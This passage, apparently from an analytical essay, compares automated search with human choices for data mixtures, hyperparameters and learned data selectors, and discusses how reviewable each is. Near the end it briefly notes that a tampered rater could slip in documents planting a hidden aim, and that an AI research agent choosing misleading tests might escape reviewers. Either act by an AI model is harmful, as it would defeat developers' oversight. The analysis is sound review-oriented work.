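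For the regression, Liu and colleagues used an ensemble of decision trees instead of a single formula to predict loss on the Pile's web text. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the result. Its average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 47.3 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for a model trained on the human mixture. The searched mixture also did better in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

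The human mixture had 14 per cent web text and 12 per cent Wikipedia, while the searched one had 87 per cent web text and less than 2 per cent Wikipedia. When the researchers trained 64 models on different mixtures, low loss on web text correlated more strongly with good benchmark results than low loss on Wikipedia did. They had expected the opposite, partly because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. They suggest that web text may be so useful because it covers so many topics.

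This result seems to count against developers' long-standing practice of giving Wikipedia extra weight for its quality. Liu and colleagues also tested a simple rule, which was to use only web text. That model scored 46.8 per cent, capturing about three-quarters of the searched mixture's gain over the human one. In a second evaluation, averaged over five runs, the human mixture scored 39.5, web text alone 41.2 and the searched mixture 41.5. The gap between the last two is about the size of the variation between runs. A person who thought of using only web text could therefore have got most of the benefit without a search, although the researchers' own experiments may have led them to the idea.

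The human mixture was also a fairly weak baseline. Nobody had tuned it for these benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues had to rescale its shares after some of the Pile's sources were removed over copyright problems. The models were too small to do much better than chance on MMLU or to solve school mathematics problems, so the comparison left out tests on which code and mathematical text might have mattered. The searched mixture contained almost no code or mathematical text, and it is hard to imagine a developer choosing it today.

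Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) provides a more recent comparison. Poolside, which builds coding models, trained two models in quick succession. People designed the data mixture for the first, and the company later concluded that it had repeated the most valuable data too often and divided the budget badly between sources. For the second, it built a search system called AutoMixer.

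AutoMixer covers more than 50 groups of data. Each search trains about 60 proxy models of half a billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, so the proxies are far larger than those in *Olmix*. The search samples random mixtures around a manually designed one, and the final mixture must stay within a fixed distance of the manual one. Poolside then tested the searched mixture against the manual one by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens.

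Scores were 43 per cent higher with the searched mixture than with the manual one on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, and 41 per cent higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both benchmarks were among the search's targets, but scores also rose on two coding benchmarks that weren't, by 39 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 16 per cent on BigCodeBench. Scores fell on four tests of commonsense reasoning, by less than 2 per cent on three of them and by 6.8 per cent on the fourth, ARC-Challenge.

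This is the best evidence here that search beats people, because Poolside had every reason to make its manual mixture a good one. The comparison still isn't fair, because the search had the results of 60 training runs, 3.6 trillion tokens in all, and the report doesn't describe giving human experts the same information and letting them try again. Some of the gain may also come from a change of goal. Experts asked to raise coding and mathematics scores at the expense of commonsense reasoning might have moved the shares in the same direction. AutoMixer also starts from the manual mixture and stays near it, so its improvement still depends on human judgment.

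### A simple rule that beat learned mixtures

A search can also lose to a rule that uses no training runs. Held, Paranjape and colleagues compared existing ways of choosing a mixture in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (January 2025), using the same data and models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. The best was UniMax, a rule that other researchers had devised for training on many languages. UniMax gives every source an equal share but limits how many times each source can repeat. Whatever a small source can't use is split equally among the others.

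In the invented example, UniMax would start with a third each of web text, code and mathematics, then cut mathematics to its limit of 20 per cent and raise the other two to 40 per cent each. The three formulas predict an average of 1.02 for this mixture, the same to two decimal places as for the best mixture the search found. The example is not evidence about real models, but it illustrates how a search can easily beat the natural distribution and still gain almost nothing over a simple rule.

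Two of the methods compared with UniMax learn their mixtures. DoReMi trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model, giving more weight to the sources on which it is furthest behind the reference. Online data mixing (ODM) adjusts each source's share during training and treats the sources like slot machines with unknown payoffs. Held and colleagues ranked 15 methods and variants on each task and averaged the ranks, once with plenty of data and once with data so scarce that most mixtures had to repeat some of it. The table gives the average ranks at the largest scale; a lower rank is better.

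| Mixture | How it was chosen | Plentiful data | Scarce data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMax | Rule | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Equal shares, no limit | Rule | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Natural distribution | Rule | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Mixture from an earlier Olmo model | People | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| ODM, better of two versions | Learned | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| DoReMi, best of three versions | Learned | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| UtiliMax, using training runs | Rule plus measurements | 4.1 | 5.0 |
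| UtiliMax, using a language model's ratings | Rule plus measurements | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The hand-set mixture, which mainly doubled the share of Wikipedia and halved that of some web text, did only slightly better than the natural distribution. So the natural distribution may not be a much weaker baseline than some mixtures experts have used, which makes the *Olmix* result a little more impressive. But UniMax, which anyone can compute in seconds, beat both the natural distribution and the hand-set mixture.

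UtiliMax, Held and colleagues' own method, adds estimates of each source's usefulness to the UniMax rule. One version gets these estimates by training a separate model on each source, the other by having a language model rate a sample of documents. At the largest scale, the first version ranked slightly behind plain UniMax and the second slightly ahead. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and Held and colleagues describe many of the differences under scarce data as insignificant. When they tested UtiliMax without its preference for spreading the shares across sources, it did poorly in at least one of the two settings, so the estimates seem to help only when something limits how far they can shift the mixture. *Olmix* applies a similar limit by pulling its mixture towards the natural distribution.

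These results leave open whether UniMax would beat a modern search. Held and colleagues didn't test the kind of regression that *RegMix* and *Olmix* use, and in *RegMix*'s own comparison that regression did better than DoReMi and ODM. The obvious experiment would compare a regression-based search, UniMax and a well-informed expert's mixture, using the same data and tests for all three. Until someone runs it, there is good evidence that searched mixtures beat careless or outdated hand-set ones, but much less evidence that they beat good simple rules.

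### From small models to large ones

All of these searches rely on the assumption that a mixture that works well for small models will also work well for large ones. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. Their regression, fitted to the smallest models, predicted the ranking of 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters with a correlation of 0.97. They did not have the resources to repeat the test at 3 billion.

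Small proxy models have worked less well for people who train commercial models. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, warn in *FastMix* against relying on proxies with fewer than half a billion parameters. On industrial data, they found that such proxies gave very noisy data shares and favored different sources than larger models did. They saw the same noise with *RegMix*, so they blame the models' size, not the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the success of 30-million-parameter proxies in *Olmix*, unless industrial data is messier or the problem appears only when the final model is much larger than 1 billion parameters.

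Their own method trains a single proxy and adjusts each source's share during training. A source's share rises if training on it moves the model's weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target text. On the Pile, this method reached an average of 48.2 per cent, compared with 47.2 for their run of *RegMix*, and its search took 1.3 hours of processor time, compared with 720. But the proxies in that test had only about a million parameters, so the researchers' own warning may apply to this result.

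A survey of the field by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, concludes that the ranking of mixtures does change with scale. Code and mathematics follow regular patterns, so they can speed up learning when there is little training data. With more data, the benefit of adding still more of them shrinks, and varied web text may become more important. The survey describes two formulas that researchers have fitted to this problem. In the simpler one, a model with *S* parameters that trains on *T* tokens has the loss

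loss = *E*(*p*) + *a*/*T*^α + *b*/*S*^β

In one formula, only *E* depends on the mixture *p*, so the gap between two mixtures is the same at every size, and the best small-scale mixture is also the best large-scale one. In the other formula, *a*, *b*, α and β also depend on the mixture, so a mixture that is worse than another at small scale can become better as the model grows. The second formula is more realistic but needs more training runs to fit.

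A longer training run also gives a search less freedom. The limits on repetition add up to *k* times the available text divided by *R*, the length of the run, so they tighten as *R* grows. In the invented example, a run of 4,000 billion tokens with a limit of four passes would have to use every token exactly four times. The natural distribution would be the only mixture allowed, and a search would gain nothing. Developers can loosen the limits by finding or generating more text. Poolside generated some for its second model, whose training mix was about 13 per cent synthetic data. The objection's first premise requires a searched mixture's lead to grow with compute, but the tightening limits mean that it need not, and none of these comparisons found that it does.

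### What a reviewer can read and check

Searching for a data mixture produces a short list of shares, however large the gain. AutoMixer's final mixture, with its groups combined, is 30.6 per cent raw code, 25.4 per cent synthetic text and code, 25.2 per cent web text, 9.0 per cent mathematics, 6.6 per cent general knowledge, and small amounts of instructions, academic papers and books. Anybody can read this list, and the longer one from a search over 64 domains still fits on a page.

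The list doesn't include reasons, though, so a reviewer has to look for them in the regression. This is fairly easy with the formulas in *Olmix*, because each coefficient links one domain to one test. If a mixture contains a lot of mathematics, the reviewer can look up which scores that is supposed to improve and by how much. The decision trees in *RegMix* are harder to read. When Chen, Murray and colleagues compared several kinds of regression using a full swarm of 128 proxies, the readable formula also led to the best model.

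Liu and colleagues don't explain why *RegMix* gave 6.4 per cent of its mixture to chat logs from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system, about seven times the share people had chosen. They also fitted a simpler, linear regression, in which philosophy papers seemed to help with every other source, yet the final mixture contained essentially none. They take such results as a sign that people can't understand how the sources interact and should leave setting the mixture to a search.

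But a reviewer doesn't need to understand every interaction. To check the chat logs, the reviewer could train a few proxies with that 6.4 per cent moved to ordinary web text. If the scores barely change, the developer can drop the chat logs and lose almost nothing. If the scores get clearly worse, the developer has a tested reason to keep the logs, even if nobody knows exactly what a model learns from them. The same check works for *FastMix*, which has no regression to inspect. It would be much harder to do if a network had picked the documents one by one, because there would be no short list of shares to vary.

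People can review a searched data mixture in the form the search produces, so hardly any of the gain comes from unreviewable parts. Data mixtures therefore add little to the forfeited share, and a developer could accept the review requirement and keep nearly all of the benefit. This would hold even if the objection's first premise were entirely right about mixtures.

A reviewer would learn more from the decisions that people made before the search began:

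- They divide the text into domains. A search can't reduce the share of bad web pages if it treats all web pages as one domain.
- They choose the tests and how much each one counts. *RegMix* aimed at web text and arrived at 87 per cent web text, while AutoMixer aimed largely at coding and mathematics and arrived at 25 per cent.
- They set the limits on repetition. In *Olmix*, loosening the limit steadily raised the share of web pages about software development and lowered that of literature.
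- They pick the starting mixture and decide how far the search may move away from it.
- When the data changes, they decide which shares to recompute. Chen, Murray and colleagues realised that new code data would overlap with web pages about software, and have no general method for spotting such overlaps automatically.

An AI research agent could make all of these decisions too, and its mistakes would be just as hard to see in the list of shares. If the agent chose tests that rewarded the wrong thing, the search would find the best mixture for those tests, and a reviewer who checked only the regression would find nothing wrong. Reviewers therefore need to examine the reasons for the tests and limits at least as closely as the shares.

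## Automated hyperparameter search against expert settings and formulas

A hyperparameter such as a learning rate is harder to question than the inclusion of mathematics text in a data mixture, because readers can't tell from the number why the developer chose it. Developers set hyperparameters by hand, by search, or with formulas that use good values for small models to calculate values for large ones.

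### How the searches work

Suppose a developer has to choose a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01 and a batch size between 32 and 512 documents, and has enough compute for 25 short training runs. Grid search would try every combination of five learning rates and five batch sizes. This is simple, but the 25 runs test only five learning rates. It also becomes impractical as the number of settings grows, since five values for each of 14 settings would take about six billion runs.

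Random search draws both settings at random for every run, so 25 runs test 25 different learning rates. This helps a lot when one setting matters much more than the other, which is common. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose settings for later ones.

Model-based search uses the finished runs to choose the next one. A popular version is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). It splits the finished runs into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest, then estimates how densely each group covers every part of the range. It favors settings for which this ratio is high:

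(density of good runs) ÷ (density of other runs)

If the good runs cluster around a learning rate of 0.001 and the rest are spread across the range, TPE tries more values near 0.001. Basic TPE treats each setting separately, so it can miss useful combinations. For example, larger batches often work best with higher learning rates.

CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, can pick up that kind of pattern. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess, tests them, then moves the centre towards the best scorers and stretches the cloud in the directions that brought improvement. If high learning rates work only with large batches, the cloud becomes a tilted ellipse, and later candidates raise or lower both settings together. The search's whole state is the centre, an overall step size, and a covariance matrix, which records how the settings vary together.

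### Nine methods on one task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods on a task from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, a language model repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve the small model. The small model has about 50 million parameters, and each trial trains it for five minutes on one graphics processor. Every method had 24 hours of training time, and the team ran each one three times with different random seeds. The goal was the lowest bits per byte on unseen text.

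A script pulled 14 settings from Karpathy's code, including four learning rates, two batch sizes and the depth of the network. People chose the range for each setting. Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC (a model-based search that uses decision trees). Four others relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how candidate settings will score. The third was an agent that proposed values for the 14 settings, and the fourth was an agent that could rewrite the training code freely. The ninth, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

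The main runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The team repeated two methods with Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, which Anthropic has since superseded.

| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Variation between runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
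| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Karpathy's starting configuration | about 0.991 | | |

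TPE improved on the hand-set configuration by about 1.4 per cent, and random search achieved only a quarter of that gain, so the choice of search method mattered here. But the hand-set configuration was only a starting point, and no expert was given 24 hours and 300 trials to improve it.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the success of classical search mainly to avoiding crashes. A trial crashes when its settings need more memory than the processor has. Both versions of LLAMBO crashed about as often as random search, even though the language model had access to the record of earlier trials. TPE and CMA-ES update an explicit record of which regions work, so they soon moved away from the ones that crashed. This can't be the whole explanation, because SMAC crashed on 36 per cent of its trials and still came close to TPE. The agent with 14 settings hardly ever crashed but did worst of all because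 it explored too little. The average distance between its successive proposals was about a seventh of TPE's.

The code-editing agent did much better with a stronger language model. With Opus 4.6, it finished 0.0002 behind TPE, far less than the variation between runs, so I would call that a tie.

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30 per cent of trials, the language model receives the proposal along with CMA-ES's centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. It can replace the proposal, and almost always does. CMA-ES then learns from the result, even when the language model chose the settings. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware better. It also raised a learning rate and switched to a type of attention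 that uses less memory, and the trial set a new best score for that run.

Centaur is meant to combine CMA-ES, which keeps track of the results, with a language model, which contributes knowledge about training. But in the one run that the team analysed in detail, the language model chose 32 per cent of the trials and produced only 25 per cent of the improvements. It may have helped mainly by rescuing bad runs, since CMA-ES alone finished anywhere between 0.9741 and 0.9829, while Centaur's results were nearly identical across seeds. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen chose 80 per cent of the trials, the score was 0.9902, close to the starting point. Centaur's lead over TPE is convincing only with Opus 4.6, since with Qwen it is just 0.0005.

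### Tests on other tasks

Centaur has done poorly elsewhere. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three tasks in tuning neural networks for tabular data, and on two of them it finished behind a method that spreads its trials evenly over the range of settings. The paper's own agent steers a Bayesian optimizer, a model-based search that predicts the score of an untested setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. The agent found good settings sooner than a standard Bayesian optimizer alone, but their final results were close.

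A newer comparison favors agents more strongly. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) let an agent write and run its own analysis code. On hyperparameter tasks it scored 0.554, against 0.432 for the best classical method, 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. The score depends mostly on progress during the search, so it rewards a good start. When the researchers hid the names of the task and its settings, the agent's average over six practical tasks, not all of them about hyperparameters, fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Much of its advantage therefore came from knowing what the settings mean, which language models learn largely from text that people wrote. In another test, a classical optimizer that took over partway through did just as well as the agent.

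Agents can look better than they are when tests allow very few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 tasks and used a scale on which 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result. The best agent averaged 0.41, random search −0.03 and TPE −0.11. But the score counts only the last trial, which for random search is a random draw, whereas a developer would keep the best of the five.

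Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, found that a good starting configuration can also make an automated search appear skilled. On eight tabular datasets, a search that used a language model began at 88.7 per cent accuracy, while random search averaged 83.7 per cent on its first trial. The higher starting accuracy came from a default configuration that people had chosen before the language model did anything. When random search started from the same default, it caught up within five trials and was ahead after 12.

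That experiment also compares a human-chosen default with search. On seven of the eight datasets, the default did about as well on held-out data as the best searches. On the eighth, random search reached 82.4 per cent and the default 73.5. These are small, easy problems, but it seems plausible that sensible defaults more widely are usually close to the best setting and occasionally far from it, and that a developer can't tell which without searching.

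### Formulas that carry settings to larger models

None of these searches would be practical on a large language model. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) note that only a few trials are feasible once a model has about 7 billion parameters, so they train an agent to extrapolate from experiments that need less compute. Most developers who face this problem use a rule instead, and these rules are the strongest argument for human-designed structure in this part of the recipe.

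The best known is maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues derived from a mathematical analysis of very wide networks. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the layer becomes eight times wider, the same learning rate moves the sum about eight times as far. μP compensates by dividing the rate by eight:

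hidden-layer learning rate = rate that worked best in the small model × (small width ÷ large width)

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that μP also rescales the initial random weights, so that each update stays about the same size relative to the weights at any width. In the original experiments, which *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reviews, the developers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the large training run.

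Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, extended the rules to deeper networks, different batch sizes and longer training. When the batch grows by a factor κ, for instance, the learning rate grows by √κ. The team, at Apple, searched for settings on a 50-million-parameter model, with separate values for 13 kinds of component, and applied them without further tuning to a run with about 600 times the compute. This run trained 1.32 times as fast as one that used the best shared settings for all components. At the small scale, the shared settings had needed 2.3 times as much training to catch up. The more elaborate search therefore kept a lead, but the lead shrank as compute grew, whereas the objection's first premise requires it to grow. (A search at full size might have kept more of it, but nobody could easily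 afford one.)

Other researchers skip the theory and fit a formula to many small runs. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and fitted

learning rate = 38.46 × *N*^−0.22 × *D*^−0.35

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. Doubling the model lowers the rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. The team then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, setting the learning rate once with this formula and once with μP. The formula did better at both sizes. The smaller model, for example, scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU with the formula and 42.2 with μP. Zhou and colleagues suggest that modern networks include a normalisation step that already keeps the layers in balance, which leaves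 μP with less to correct. They also found almost no benefit from separate learning rates for different components. This is hard to square with Apple's result, though Apple tuned many settings besides the learning rate and used a different kind of network.

These rules still depend on search. μP doesn't give the best learning rate for the small model, which has to be found by search, and Zhou's formula gets its constants from a search over seven learning rates at each size. People specify the form of the relationship and use small experiments to find the numbers, which makes search practical for models that nobody could tune directly.

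Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when tuning a small model and using its setting on a large one saves compute. Suppose that as width *n* grows, the best achievable loss approaches its limit at the rate *n*^−α and the best setting approaches its limit at the rate *n*^−β. Near the optimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in the setting, so using a setting tuned at width *n* adds about *n*^−2β to the large model's loss. With a large enough budget, tuning a small model is therefore more compute-efficient than tuning the large one directly if 2β is greater than α. Ghosh and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which the best learning rate suddenly shifted at a width of 8,192, so a developer who tuned on narrower networks would have chosen a poor learning rate without any warning.

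*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that μP doesn't always find the best settings and that the small model should be at least about 500 units wide. New architectures can also require new derivations, such as the one Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out in *GQA-μP* for a widely used form of attention.

### Elaborate searches that barely beat simple ones

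Some of the early evidence for automated design looked weaker once researchers compared it with simpler searches. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used 800 graphics processors to search for network architectures, and many groups then developed cleverer methods. Two years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search over the same kinds of architecture. With early stopping of weak candidates, it did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both of their benchmarks. Another group found that several leading search methods did no better on average than picking architectures at random from the same spaces, because people had designed those spaces so well that even a random choice was usually good.

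Data augmentation, which alters training images by rotating them or changing their colours, has a similar history. Google's AutoAugment learned a policy for which changes to apply and how strongly, which took thousands of processor hours. In 2019, Ekin Cubuk, who had led that work, and colleagues replaced it with RandAugment, which picks changes at random and has two settings: how many to apply and how strongly. A small grid search is enough to set both. On the ImageNet image benchmark, RandAugment matched AutoAugment with one standard network and beat it with a larger one, with 85.0 per cent accuracy to 84.4. The researchers found that larger networks and larger datasets needed stronger changes, so a policy learned on a small model did not suit a large one. With only two settings, developers could tune the full-size model directly.

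These cases weaken the objection's first premise because they show that a search's success can depend heavily on what people chose for it to search over. They don't show that hand-set choices beat search, since random search and a small grid are searches too. RandAugment also shows that a shorter, more readable recipe can perform better because it leaves less to search.

### Numbers without reasons

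A hyperparameter search returns a list of numbers without reasons for choosing them. Reviewers can look up what each of the 14 values from the autoresearch task does, but by a strict standard they can't review the list without those reasons. Many expert settings would fail the same standard, including those the Olmo 3 team carried over from its previous model. It would be odd to reject a number because a search found it but accept the same number because somebody remembered it, so a fair rule would require evidence in both cases.

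Transfer rules can supply some of that evidence because they make predictions a reviewer can check. If μP works for a given network, the best base learning rate should be the same at two different small widths, which a few short runs can test. Rules also help a reviewer spot settings that need explaining. For example, the larger Olmo 3 model used a learning rate of 0.0006, double the original 0.0003, but Apple's square-root rule would raise it only to about 0.0004 for the larger batch. That doesn't prove 0.0006 was wrong, but a reviewer could ask what justified the rest of the increase.

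A rule's predictions may be more reliable than the theory behind it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that μP transfers learning rates well across model sizes even where its assumptions don't hold, and that the higher learning rate it gives the embedding layer is important for stable training. A reviewer should therefore trust a prediction that has passed a test more than an elegant derivation.

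If nobody can justify an exact value, replacing it with a nearby one usually does little harm. Zhou and colleagues found that, near the best learning rate, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error on a logarithmic scale. On such a curve, a rate 10 per cent above the best one raises the loss about a fiftieth as much as a rate double the best one. The curve doesn't hold everywhere, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found "cliffs" beyond which training fails completely, so the reviewer should test the replacement on a small model first. With that precaution, searched settings probably add very little to the forfeited share.

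Some reasons are also missing only because nobody asked for them. Ferreira and colleagues told the language model in Centaur to return numbers without any explanation, and explained its choice of batch sizes themselves. Brunzema and colleagues instead required their agent to state before every trial what it believed and what it expected to learn. Those statements might be wrong or incomplete, but a reviewer could compare each one with the result that followed.

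## Learned data selectors and learned update rules

A reviewer who doubts a learning rate found by automated search can test nearby values. This check doesn't work when part of the recipe is a neural network, with thousands or millions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one. Developers have built two kinds of network for this role: data selectors, which choose the documents a model trains on, and update rules, which determine how training changes the model. The objection's second premise, that nobody can make such recipes reviewable without losing performance, is most plausible here.

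### How DataRater learns to score documents

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a network to estimate how much a language model would gain from training on each document. They wanted to replace the usual practice of writing filtering rules and tuning the proportions of each source by hand. They argue that people should specify the result they want from training, such as low loss on some chosen text, and let a learned method work out how to achieve it. They expect this to matter more as developers turn to synthetic data, which is unlimited in quantity but very uneven in quality.

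The method uses two networks. The rater reads a document and gives it a score *s*. Within a batch of *N* documents, the scores determine how much each one counts:

importance *q*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*_N))

The importances add up to 1. If a batch held only two documents, with scores of 0 and 1.1, their importances would be about 0.25 and 0.75.

The other network, the inner model, is an ordinary language model. For each document there is a gradient *g*ᵢ, a list of numbers describing how the loss on that document would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The inner model takes a training step in which important documents have more influence:

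new weights = old weights − α × (*q*₁*g*₁ + … + *q*_N *g*_N)

Here α is the learning rate. (The real system uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step, but the plain version is easier to follow.)

After a couple of these steps, the team measures the inner model's loss on held-out documents. This is the outer loss, and the rater's job is to make it small. Every operation between the scores and the outer loss is smooth, so calculus gives the effect of a slightly higher score. For a single plain step, the result is

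change in outer loss per unit of *s*ᵢ = −α × *q*ᵢ × (*h*·*g*ᵢ − batch average of *h*·*g*)

where *h* is the gradient of the outer loss and the average weights each document by its importance. The product *h*·*g*ᵢ is large when training on document *i* pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the held-out text. A document that helps more than the batch average should therefore get a higher score, and one that helps less should get a lower score. The rater adjusts its own weights accordingly. *FastMix* applied much the same idea to whole sources, but the rater reads the text itself, so what it learns carries over to documents outside its training data.

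Calian and colleagues differentiated through two inner steps, after finding that more steps made little difference. They trained a separate 50-million-parameter rater for each of three datasets. Each rater learned from eight inner models of 400 million parameters, which the team restarted from time to time so that the rater would learn from models at different stages of training. A developer can then use the finished rater to score a large batch of documents and discard the lowest-scoring ones.

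In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data matched one trained on the unfiltered data with 46.6 per cent less compute. That figure accounts for the compute used to score the documents, but not the compute used to train the rater, which was about 58.4 per cent of one full run of the 1-billion-parameter model. Even in the best case, a developer training a single model of this size would use more compute overall, and would save compute only after training a second. Calian and colleagues expect developers to use each rater for many models, some of them much larger. That seems reasonable, since the raters improved 73 of 84 scores and helped models of all four sizes tested, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, though even 1 billion is still small.

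### What hand-made filters had already captured

The three datasets had been cleaned to very different degrees, with the Pile cleaned the least. C4 is web text that its creators cleaned with hand-written rules, for instance by deleting lines that don't end in punctuation and removing repeated passages. The third dataset is a version of C4 with much less of this cleaning. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter models, with accuracy averaged over the paper's five benchmarks. The losses are comparable only within a row, because each row uses its own held-out text.

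| Dataset | Share the rater discards | Held-out loss, without → with rater | Average accuracy, without → with rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 45.6% → 47.7% |
| C4, lightly cleaned | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 41.9% → 42.4% |
| C4, fully cleaned | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 48.1% → 48.9% |

The fully cleaned C4 had little left for the rater to remove. Held-out loss fell by 0.01, and loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.95 to 2.97. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but scores on single benchmarks vary a lot at this size. On the lightly cleaned version, one benchmark score rose by 1.9 points and another fell by 2.3.

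In a rough comparison using the two versions of C4, simple hand-written rules raised benchmark scores far more than the learned rater did. Without the rater, the model trained on fully cleaned text scored 6.2 points higher than the model trained on lightly cleaned text. Applying the rater to the lightly cleaned text closed only half a point of that gap.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because Calian and colleagues trained the rater to speed up learning on the whole lightly cleaned dataset, junk included, whereas the rules favor the tidy English prose that benchmarks use. A rater trained to speed up learning on such prose might have closed much more of the gap. But that is a problem for the argument that people should specify only what they want, because they would have to specify it well. In this case, the handwritten rules about punctuation seem to have been closer to what a developer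 would want than the held-out loss was.

A developer who didn't use DataRater on well-cleaned web text would therefore lose very little. The loss might be greater for other kinds of data. People have had decades to learn what a bad web page looks like, but Calian and colleagues think the method may be most useful for synthetic text or sensor readings, where human intuition helps less.

A reviewer can get some idea of what a rater has learned by reading the documents it rejects. On the Pile, these contained garbled characters, scanning errors, long stretches of blank space, tables of numbers, text entirely in capitals and private encryption keys. A programmer could write rules to detect most of these, and AI research agents have begun to write selection rules as ordinary programs. The paper doesn't compare the rater with rules derived from it, so it is unclear how much of the 46.6 per cent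 such rules would keep.

The target is also much easier to review than the rater, since it consists of a loss and a set of held-out documents. Calian and colleagues warn that a biased or malicious target would produce a biased or malicious rater, and they recommend auditing both the target and the selected data. But even if the target is sound, somebody could tamper with the rater so that it also lets through a few thousand documents meant to plant a hidden aim. The held-out loss might hardly change, and a person reading samples would probably miss the added documents.

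### A simple classifier and human ideas of quality

Most developers who use a learned selector use one much simpler than DataRater. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes an influential example, a filter that learns from examples of good and bad text, as Olmo 3's quality classifier does. The filter uses fastText, a small and very fast classifier, to score each document based on its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The developer then keeps a fixed percentage of the documents, taking those with the highest scores.

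The team left nearly all of fastText's settings at their defaults and spent most of its effort on choosing the good examples. Half of these came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The rest came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the team kept only threads with at least three comments and a best answer scoring 5 or more. The bad examples were random web pages. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, the good examples did not include Wikipedia or books, the sources people have usually treated as the standard of good writing.

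*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the fastText filter can outperform AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether each document is helpful. It also costs far less to run than filters built on language models. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that a language-model filter would need about 6,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time to score 15 trillion tokens, while fastText could do it in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors.

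Judgements like a human reader's therefore seem to be a poor guide to which text is useful for training. *RegMix* also supports this, since it found that web text predicted benchmark results better than Wikipedia did. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) later looked at documents to which the classifier gave almost no chance of being good, and found that many were well written and informative. This is apparently because the classifier's examples of good text are mostly questions and answers, so it learned to mark down news articles and other text in a different format.

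The paper treats these cases as errors, and they may well be. But a reader can't establish that from the articles alone, since a well-written article might add little to what the model learns elsewhere. Training two small models, one with the rejected news articles and one without, would show whether rejecting them was a mistake. A reviewer who only reads samples could confirm that a selector isn't making bizarre choices, but couldn't tell whether those choices improve the model.

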